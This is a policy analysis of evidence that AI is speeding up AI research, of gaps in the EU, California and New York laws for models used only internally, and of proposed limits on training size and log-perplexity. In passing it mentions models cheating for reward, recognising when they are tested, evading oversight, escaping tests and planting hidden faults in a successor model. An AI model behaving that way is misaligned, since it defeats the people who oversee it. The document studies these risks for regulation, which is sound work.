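In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample and how Anthropic framed the questions. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate research.

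Two other measures concern how independently the models work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Also in September, OpenAI said it had achieved an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work, and according to Help Net Security, they had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Neither measure shows how fast new models improve.

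### METR's measurement of the pace

METR's report of 5 November 2026 compared how fast Anthropic's models gained points on the AECI before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to passages quoted by Zvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, headcounts and internal surveys, and they interviewed about 15 key employees.

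More broadly, METR judged that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute as an alternative explanation for the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On a simple reading, if the pace doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. The pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast.

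This finding is far below what staff reported in informal Slack polls in October, when users of the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company to the same degree. Several employees may wait for the same chips, for example, or produce more code than their colleagues can review. But the finding is still well above what some informed outsiders expected. Zvi recalls that Greenblatt had forecast an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

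Much of this acceleration happened while AI was still mainly an assistant. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it was starting to. A rule that applied only to full recursive self-improvement would therefore have missed the doubling that METR found.

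Outsiders must take much of the finding on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models. It also criticised Anthropic's public risk report from August, saying it understated the acceleration at the time.

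METR lists several ways it could be wrong. The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast. On the other hand, further automation could already be speeding up research more than the scores capture. METR saw no convincing evidence that a bottleneck would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

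### Why the estimates differ

Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling in September. Its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure of 1.9 to including newer, unreleased models. The 1.7 is also well within METR's confidence interval, so these estimates do not really conflict.

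Zvi argues that someone looking only at public models could plausibly see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks that interpretation doesn't hold once internal models are included. An outsider who enforced an increment limit by tracking only released models could therefore miss an acceleration that had already begun.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, took a more sceptical view in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026). He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He also converted Anthropic's scores to the ECI to compare them with other companies' models. On that scale, Mythos Preview appeared roughly on the industry's existing trend, whereas on Anthropic's own index it represented about six months of progress in 2.2 months.

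Both results can be right, because METR examined whether Anthropic was improving faster than before, while Naam examined whether the industry's frontier was. A company that starts below the industry's trend can speed up sharply and catch up to it while the trend stays the same. METR's warning about Anthropic's slow early progress fits this explanation. The flat results at OpenAI more directly challenge the idea that models are rapidly getting better at research, but they concern another company and a particular set of tasks. A model can also speed up its users by writing routine code without doing any better on the hardest research problems.

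In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham used METR's *Notes* to introduce a paper that models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration without further help.

A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows that progress can slow even when every new model speeds up research. Suppose each model multiplies the speed of research by f, but the next improvement of the same size takes h times as much work because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Each generation then takes h/f times as long as the one before. If the first generation takes six months, f is 1.5 and h is 1.3, the next two take about 5.2 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If f is 1.3 and h is 1.5, they take about 6.9 and 8 months, and progress slows. METR's finding that AI has sped up research is compatible with either outcome.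 METR did not find strong diminishing returns, which makes acceleration more plausible, but it had only about a year of faster progress to examine.

### Months or capability

The known delays do not show that the gap has grown in months. Delays ranged from roughly two to nine months between 2022 and 2025, and those in 2026 so far fall within that range, although Model 2's had not ended when METR reported. There is stronger evidence that each month of delay now represents a larger gap in capability. If Anthropic's earlier pace matched the industry's 15 points a year, a three-month delay once meant a gap of just under 4 points. At METR's estimate of 1.9 times that pace, the same delay would mean a gap of about 7 points. Under a cap of 5 points, the company could have released a model with the smaller gap at once, but not one with the larger gap.

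The only gap measured directly is much smaller, at 1.5 points between Model 2 and Anthropic's other models in August. Anthropic finished Models 3 and 4 later, so the gap had probably widened by November. A reasonable estimate of Anthropic's gap is therefore a few months and a few index points, and more in the skills that matter for AI research. The evidence for a large gap at OpenAI is mostly Axios's unnamed sources and the published mathematics.

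Delays before release may now lengthen too. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI demands stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, and that Axios's sources said more capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards. If that is true, each new model could take longer to make safe enough for release. Anthropic's November pause in general releases further delays models that already exist. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also pushed back the full internal deployment of one model, so its own staff must wait as well as its customers.

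## Whether existing laws reach models used only inside the company

No law in force appears to set an increment limit. The European Union's AI Act and the state laws of California and New York set neither a cap nor a minimum interval, and Amodei was still asking Congress for a speed limit in November 2026. The state laws are instead intended "to create more transparency", according to both the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act and the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Both add that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. Brookings describes the California law as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

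These laws still matter for an increment limit because whoever drafts one will probably borrow terms from them. If Congress capped the capability of any model that a company "deploys" and copied California's definition of the word, the cap would not cover any model that only the company's own staff use. Other phrases in the same laws apply more broadly.

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

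The AI Act imposes duties when a company places a system or model on the market, by first making it available in the EU, or puts a system into service, by supplying it for first use. Under Article 3(11), supplying a system for the company's "own use" counts as putting it into service. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, conclude that using an AI system internally in the EU can therefore trigger the Act.

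Models are harder to cover than systems, because Article 2(1)(a) mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. A system is a model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it do a job. Under Recital 97, a passage in the Act's preamble, a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system that it puts into service. Kwon and Casper expect this to cover most general-purpose models in internal use, because a model can't do much work until the company connects it to company computers and tools.

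The recital also exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But under the recital, models with systemic risk, the most capable general-purpose models, should always be subject to the relevant duties. An increment limit would target these models. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not bind them as articles do, and important parts of this interpretation remain untested.

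Two exemptions cover research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, so it stops applying once a company's employees start using the system in their work. Article 2(6) excludes systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think the second exemption covers scientific tools, such as models that researchers deliberately make faulty in order to study the faults, but not systems that speed up commercial product development. A company would probably reply that AI research is scientific research. If a court agreed, a limit based on this wording might not cover systems that automate AI research at all.

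The July 2025 code of practice sets out how developers who sign it can meet their duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess and reduce those risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A change in the computing power used for training or inference, or in the model's tools, can trigger a fresh assessment. Signatories must report serious incidents even if they never release the model. However, they define their own risk tiers and judge for themselves whether a change has undermined their earlier case that the model is safe, so a long series of small changes might never trigger a new assessment.

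The code also requires a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results when a company places the model on the market. For an internal model, according to Kwon and Casper, regulators mainly receive a general description of the company's safety procedures. This seems to conflict with their interpretation of Recital 97, under which an internal model can count as placed on the market and should then need the detailed report too.

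Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a company to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a company that refuses. Withdrawing a model from the market has little effect if the company never sold it. The Commission might instead ask the company to restrict the model's internal use to reduce risk, but the article does not mention halting a training run.

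### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party. This includes a limited release to chosen customers but not use by the developer's own staff. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model (DLA Piper, 2025), so it does not have to publish one for a model it uses only internally.

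SB 53 covers internal use through separate duties on large developers, those with revenue above $500 million a year. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments when they decide whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of the risks of internal use every quarter. The law does not define "extensively", so a company could measure use by hours, users or the share of its code that the model writes, and might get a different answer with each measure.

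An analysis for the California State Assembly lists several exemptions, including risks from information already public in much the same form and from lawful federal government activity. Legislators also narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cases of actual harm. If a model escaped from an internal test and hurt nobody, the developer might not have to tell the state, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers have 15 days to report a qualifying incident, or 24 hours if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

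Developers can also treat the framework as paperwork. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as proof that the company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real". A company can keep two documents without acting in bad faith, since it may promise more in its own policy than it wants a court to enforce, but California can hold it only to the weaker one.

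New York amended its RAISE Act to bring it close to the California law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It defines "deploy" the same way, imposes the same separate duties on internal use and also leaves "extensively" undefined. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the law exempts academic research, and its final version dropped outside audits as well as the whistleblower protection that California's law gives some employees.

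New York is stricter in other respects. Developers have only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies have in-house. The office can also make rules, and it might use that authority to define "extensively". Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), so a fine of that size would hardly deter it from using a valuable model.

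Illinois passed SB 315 in early 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei groups it with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report critical incidents. He contrasts these laws with the binding rules he thinks should come next, including a power to block dangerous models. By that description, Illinois officials cannot stop a company from training a model or using it internally. His description leaves unclear whether the law's disclosure duties cover internal use.

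Officials in California and New York have no such power either. They can penalise a developer that fails to report or breaks its own framework, but the developer may keep using the model.

The US government has nevertheless restricted in-house use through export controls, a different kind of law. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the government restricted it within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the model underneath it. The ban covered non-citizens among Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it had no option but to disable both models for all users. However, export controls depend on who uses a model, and would not obviously stop American staff from using it to build a successor.

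### What two reviews of the law concluded

In April 2025, before the California and New York bills became law, Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use. They claimed only that the texts could cover internal deployment under particular interpretations.

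Kwon and Casper, describing the situation in January 2026, had more specific laws to examine and found three gaps, including unclear scope, as with the word "extensively", and compliance checks at fixed points even though internal models change all the time. Suppose a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March it may be a substantially different system, but if the company classes each change as minor, it doesn't have to disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. That summary also leaves out the underlying test data.

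Kwon and Casper's third gap is unequal information, since regulators learn about an internal model mainly from the company itself. In their account, the problem is circular because officials need information to establish that a law applies, but often cannot demand that information until they have established that it does.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, shows the problem most clearly. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would first have to know which company to ask. The bill would also prohibit developers from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore ignore its duty to cooperate for years without violating the prohibition,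 as long as it kept the model in its custody.

Both papers find that existing legal language covers some internal use and that oversight of that use is weak. They differ over how much the coverage achieves. Stix and colleagues asked what the language could mean, whereas Kwon and Casper also asked what a regulator would learn and when. The new California and New York statutes define deployment as access for a third party, which rules out the broad reading of "deploy" that Stix and colleagues could give vaguer texts. Separate provisions on internal use restore much of the lost coverage, but only by requiring reports and assessments.

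Kwon and Casper suggest that legislators could base duties on what a model does, which would avoid the argument over what counts as research. A duty might apply once the company relies on the model for important work, gives it access to sensitive infrastructure or runs it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would find such conditions hard to check from outside. Numerical thresholds would be easier to verify, but they could catch harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

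### A model that writes its successor's code

Suppose a large developer trains Model A, a frontier model with systemic risk, and decides never to release it. Its engineers in Paris, San Francisco, New York and Chicago use Model A to write most of the code for its successor, Model B.

The company has put Model A into service in Paris for its own use. If Kwon and Casper are right about Recital 97, the model also counts as placed on the market, and the research exemption does not apply because Model B is a commercial product. The company must then assess whether Model A might, for example, insert hidden faults into Model B. But if only the American offices use Model A, the company has not put it into service in the EU, and the Act does not clearly apply to it. The risk of hidden faults could still come under review when the company releases Model B in Europe, since the code of practice covers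 risks that arise during a model's development, but by then Model A will have finished its work on Model B.

If the company is in San Francisco, it need not publish a transparency report about Model A, because it has not deployed the model. Using Model A to write most of its successor's code is surely extensive use in the ordinary sense, so the company should review its risk assessment before that work starts. It must also include the risks in its quarterly summary. If the company finishes Model A in early January and Model B at the end of February, the state might not receive a summary that mentions Model A until after Model B has replaced it.

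From January 2027, the New York office has nearly the same duties, and the company must have registered. In Chicago, coverage depends on whether SB 315 has separate provisions for internal use, as the other two states' laws do. If it imposes duties only when outsiders get access, none of them apply to Model A.

None of this depends on how much better Model A is than the company's last model. The company could comply with all four laws whether Model A was 5 points ahead on the ECI or 50. If a legislator attached a cap to one of the existing phrases, the choice of phrase would determine whether the cap applied to Model A.

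| Wording | Where it appears | Would a cap with this wording cover Model A? |
|---|---|---|
| "Placing on the market" | EU AI Act | Only with the help of Recital 97 |
| "Putting into service", including for "own use" | EU AI Act | Yes, if staff in the EU use it |
| "Deploy" | California and New York | No |
| "Use it extensively internally" | California and New York | Probably, but the law does not define the term |
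| "Developing, deploying, or operating" | New York's registration duty | Yes, if any of this happens in New York |

The New York wording is the broadest because it covers development, so it could apply before Model A was finished. It currently only requires the company to identify itself.

### A power to block training and internal use

Amodei's November proposal would give the government the power these laws lack. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or deploying it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set thresholds without a matching improvement in safety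 and security. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes this as a power to halt development temporarily. Amodei rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so the power would apply to particular models whose safeguards had not kept up with their capabilities.

An agency with this power could order the company to stop using Model A, or forbid it to train Model B until its safeguards caught up. A separate rule in the same proposal would delay Model A's work on Model B by 60 to 90 days.

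The proposal asked for control over training, which went well beyond what Amodei had wanted five months earlier, in June. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI models with aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers, and called for a power to block or reverse a model's release. Amodei warned then that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to propose such rules before the evidence supported them.

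The June essay would let the government use this power only after an independent assessment and only for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. It also calls for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" but doesn't specify what that protection would be. Obvious candidates are written reasons, a time limit and a right of appeal. These would matter more for a power over training, because a company whose training run has stopped may have nothing new to sell later.

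*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. One objection concerns the officials who would hold the power. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the regulators. The complaint overlooks the June safeguard against favouritism, but Le Pogam has a point, because the safeguard is still a promise with no procedure for carrying it out. The Fable order also shows how blunt government intervention can be, since a restriction on foreign nationals ended up cutting off every user. A statute limited to four risks and based on independent tests should be more predictable than an export order, and a company could more easily show that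 an official had exceeded it.

Other critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused the company in 2025 of regulatory capture, in which a leading firm shapes its industry's rules for its own benefit. In August, Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones, often by exempting developers below a certain level of revenue or training spending. Such exemptions would help a start-up with a modest model, but they would do less for a new company that had to satisfy an agency before training a frontier model when established companies already had theirs. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom UA.News cites in Anthropic's defence, argues that capture usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate over AI regulation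 is public. Critics can answer that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress became public in October only through a leak.

InfoCom notes President Trump's argument that strict rules could slow American companies and let China catch up. Amodei's answer is to tighten export controls at the same time, so that American developers keep enough of a lead to proceed more carefully. The objection is more serious for a power to block internal work than for a release limit, because developers can still use a country's best unreleased models in an emergency, but only if they were allowed to train them.

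Others consider the power too weak. Representative Greg Casar wrote in a social media post, quoted by Common Dreams, that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. Zvi supports compulsory risk reports and tests but doubts that they would constrain developers. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a reluctant developer couldn't easily game, and he notes that the major companies already test their models before release without being bound by the results. The power to block is meant to give those requirements force, but an agency would still need good evidence before using it.

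That evidence would be harder to get for internal models than for released ones. Kwon and Casper list a simpler sanction, forbidding a company to release new models until it shows that its internal work complies. Officials could enforce such a ban without entering the company's offices, though it would have little effect on a company that does not depend on sales. Both sanctions also depend on someone discovering the violation in time. An agency that first learned of Model A from a quarterly summary could not block Model A's work on Model B if Model B already existed. This is one reason Amodei pairs the power to block such work with embedded evaluators.

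## Limits that attach to training

A limit on training would apply before anyone could use, distil or steal Model A. If the law had forbidden the company to train a model that strong, its engineers would have had to write Model B's code with an older model, and no court would need to decide what "deploy" or "extensively" means.

Such a limit would also stop the internal-public gap from growing. In the earlier example, the gap reached 40 points after two years under a release limit of 10 points a year. If the same limit applied to training, the internal model could lead only by what the company gained while testing each model for release. With three months of testing, that would be 2.5 points.

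A training limit does not restrict how a company uses the models it is allowed to train, so staff could still run thousands of copies of a permitted model on AI research. The limit also needs a substitute for a capability score, because nobody can run benchmarks on a model that has not been trained yet. Existing proposals use either the size of the training run or log-perplexity.

### A ceiling on size that rises on a schedule

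The size of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or elementary calculations, that the computers perform. A common rule of thumb estimates it from the number of weights in the model, N, and the number of tokens it trains on, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 1.7 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A company knows the number of weights and tokens before training starts, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance.

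A rolling threshold is a ceiling on training size that rises at fixed intervals:

C(t) = C₀ × k^⌊t/T⌋

Here C₀ is the first ceiling, k is the factor by which the ceiling rises, T is the time between rises, and the brackets round t/T down to a whole number. If the ceiling triples every year, companies can train models up to three times the size of the first ceiling in the second year and nine times in the third. The rule is an increment limit on size, in which k caps each step and T sets the minimum time between steps. It is meant to give alignment researchers time to study models of one size, and build tests from what they learn, before anyone trains the next size.

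Companies would probably all start new training runs as soon as the ceiling rose. One version of the idea would therefore give every company the same training period, testing period and release date. A company would gain nothing by rushing its tests, since it could not release its model any earlier. Evaluators could also compare the new models side by side.

The ceiling could instead rise smoothly, by about 10% a month or 2% a week for a threefold rise each year. Evaluators could then reuse more of their tests from one model to the next, but they would lose the side-by-side comparison. A company might also rush its training to launch a model before slightly larger ones made it look old. A fixed period for training and testing, counted separately for each run, would remove much of that pressure. With this addition, the smooth version seems better suited to an increment limit because it avoids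 an annual date on which every company's model becomes three times larger.

Both versions are seriously flawed because better training methods achieve more with the same number of operations. Historically, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of about 3 each year. At that rate, a ceiling that triples each year lets the effective size of training grow ninefold a year. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to cut the ceiling by two-thirds every year.

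### A fixed ceiling and a ban on research

That estimate of a threefold annual fall is central to a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty's ceiling does not rise on a schedule, though the members could change it.

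The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is low even by 2025 standards, when DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous. People could keep using existing models.

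Anyone who owned more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, 16 chips would need about four years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so violating it in secret would be slow. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take them only two weeks.

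The coalition would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty's verification methods. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research controversial and normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for an exception, one of which is that algorithms keep improving. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10²² FLOP could match a present-day run of 10²⁴ after about 4.2 years. The 16 unmonitored chips could then do in two weeks what would take them four years today.

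Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of about 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and another such discovery might come with little warning. Researchers might also find a wholly different approach to AI that needs far less computing power, and a ceiling on FLOP would then achieve little.

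Governments would enforce the ban by gathering intelligence, interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of forbidden research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

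The draft depends on stopping before a model can substantially automate AI development. Scher and colleagues warn that if such a model already exists, governments must control inference as well as training, and that such controls would be more invasive. METR's finding that AI had helped to double Anthropic's pace by October 2026 suggests that this condition is already partly met. The finding also weakens the plan for enforcing the research ban, because inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but interviews reveal less about research that AI agents carry out in a data centre.

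### A limit on log-perplexity

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting what training achieves rather than its size. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he published the proposal on 22 November 2026. The limit would use log-perplexity and other measurements, and developers would follow it until monitoring reached a stated milestone.

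His case rests on how companies build models. According to OpenAI, most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and later techniques mainly draw out abilities that pretraining created. Log-perplexity has stayed informative since GPT-2, while benchmarks go out of date as models master them. The table shows OpenAI's scores alongside the range that Pachocki expects to matter next, again converted to typical probabilities.

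| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | Productive use of step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A later model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | None yet | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last of these ranges but doesn't know what they will be. He also fears a feedback loop. His team gave its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one began to solve them in quick succession. He thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring would probably not improve fast enough to keep up. He acknowledges that AI research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. The analogy is therefore imperfect, since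 experiments take time and chips.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking alignment to become less reliable, partly because models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. PYMNTS notes that he set neither a first limit nor a date. Exame adds that the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation, not the ceiling he wants companies to adopt.

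A log-perplexity limit would apply to unreleased models as directly as a size limit does. Engineers can measure log-perplexity repeatedly during a training run, so a company could stop before crossing the limit. The measure would also reflect better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on FLOP does not account for. But Pachocki lists four weaknesses, each of which would create problems for a legislator.

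The scores are hard to compare across companies, which use different training data, different test data and different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose a passage contains 1,000 bytes. One company's tokenizer cuts it into 250 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80. Another's cuts it into 200 tokens, and its model scores 0.95. The first model appears to be better. Dividing each model's total by the number of bytes reverses the result:

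bits per byte = (tokens × log-perplexity) / (bytes × ln 2)

The first model needs 0.289 bits per byte and the second needs 0.274, so the second predicts the passage better. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested this measure as a solution, according to Zvi. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's directly, at 0.819, only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and used the same tokenizer.

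A common formula would not solve the problem of test data, however. OpenAI tests on its own internal code, so a model trained mostly on scientific papers would look weaker than it is. A developer under a limit benefits from a worse score and could get one by training on less of the kind of data used in the test. Regulators would need varied test data that companies could not see in advance.

Log-perplexity also doesn't correspond to any task people care about. Zvi accepts that models' abilities have grown as their scores have fallen, but he asks how much one causes the other, since nearly everything about these models improves over time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI risk, worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, though he notes that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4.

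The measure can miss a lot of progress made outside pretraining. Zvi points out that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI developed its reasoning models in that period. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the limit would hardly have slowed OpenAI until late 2025, though it might have held back the larger GPT-4.5.

The size of a step depends on the unknown floor, the lowest score a perfect predictor could achieve. If that floor is 0.60, a fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same fall removes only 22%. So negotiators could agree on a number without knowing how large a step they had permitted.

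OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and the company, followed on 30 November. It calls for limits on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people, and for developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the statement presents perplexity, alongside other evaluations, as the most promising basis for those thresholds, and says the test for passing the first should focus on whether people can still monitor the models.

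Pachocki would lift a limit once monitoring reached its milestone, but Altman and Brockman say in their statement that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Some limit might therefore remain after researchers had solved alignment. In a post quoted by Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". Neither he nor the statement, as reported, proposes a number.

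### What each limit misses

A company can keep improving its models in several ways without breaking a training limit. The table shows how far each design restricts them.

| Source of improvement | Rolling size ceiling | IASEAI draft | Log-perplexity limit | Tighter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Missed if only pretraining counts | Included in total training FLOP | Missed | Count every stage, or add tests of ability |
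| Longer reasoning at inference | Missed | Missed for permitted models | Missed | A limit on inference |
| Better algorithms | Missed | Banned, if inspectors can detect the research | Covered for pretraining | Lower the size ceiling each year |
| Distillation | Mostly missed | Restricted by rules on methods in approved runs | Partly covered | Count the larger model's training too |
| Many small experiments | Missed | Research ban only, below 10²² FLOP | Missed until a large run uses the results | A cap on total research computing |
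| Abilities unknown until after training | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved | Pause each run for tests |

Post-training is the easiest gap to close in principle. A size rule could count every operation in a model's history, including those that produced the base model, so that a company could not train up to the ceiling, rename the model and keep training. The accounting would be awkward because, during reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses chips in much the same way as ordinary inference. The rule would have to specify that those attempts count as training. A log-perplexity limit could close the gap only by adding a second measurement, such as a benchmark of finished models, which would bring back the problems of capability scores.

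Longer reasoning is harder to limit because it needs no further training. A company can let a permitted model reason for an hour instead of a minute, or run hundreds of copies on a problem and keep the best answer. Regulators could require tests with as much reasoning as the company can afford and base the next permitted step on the results. They would then know how strong the model is, but the company could still use it in-house with even more reasoning time.

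Distillation remains possible because models above the ceiling may already exist when the law takes effect. For example, gpt-oss-120B, whose weights are public, took five times as many operations to train as the IASEAI draft would permit. A rule could count the larger model's operations towards the smaller one's total, but this would be difficult to enforce when a company had bought the larger model's answers from a competitor or collected them from the web. A log-perplexity test would detect some of the gain from distillation, though a small model can learn to imitate good solutions without becoming much better at predicting ordinary text.

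Small experiments easily fall below a ceiling on the size of each run. A hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP use about as many operations as one run of 10²⁴, but none of them needs approval under the IASEAI draft. A lower threshold would cover more of these runs, but also a great deal of harmless university research. Limiting a company's total research computing would be more direct than limiting each run.

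Tighter wording of a limit cannot reveal a model's abilities before training. A company can state the size of a run in advance and track its log-perplexity along the way, yet still discover at the end that the model is far better at hacking than anyone expected. A regulator could make such surprises smaller by requiring the company to stop at several points, test the unfinished model and continue only if the results were acceptable. But the tests would have to include some post-training, because tests of a raw base model often miss what it can do. The company would also need to secure the weights from the first test onwards.

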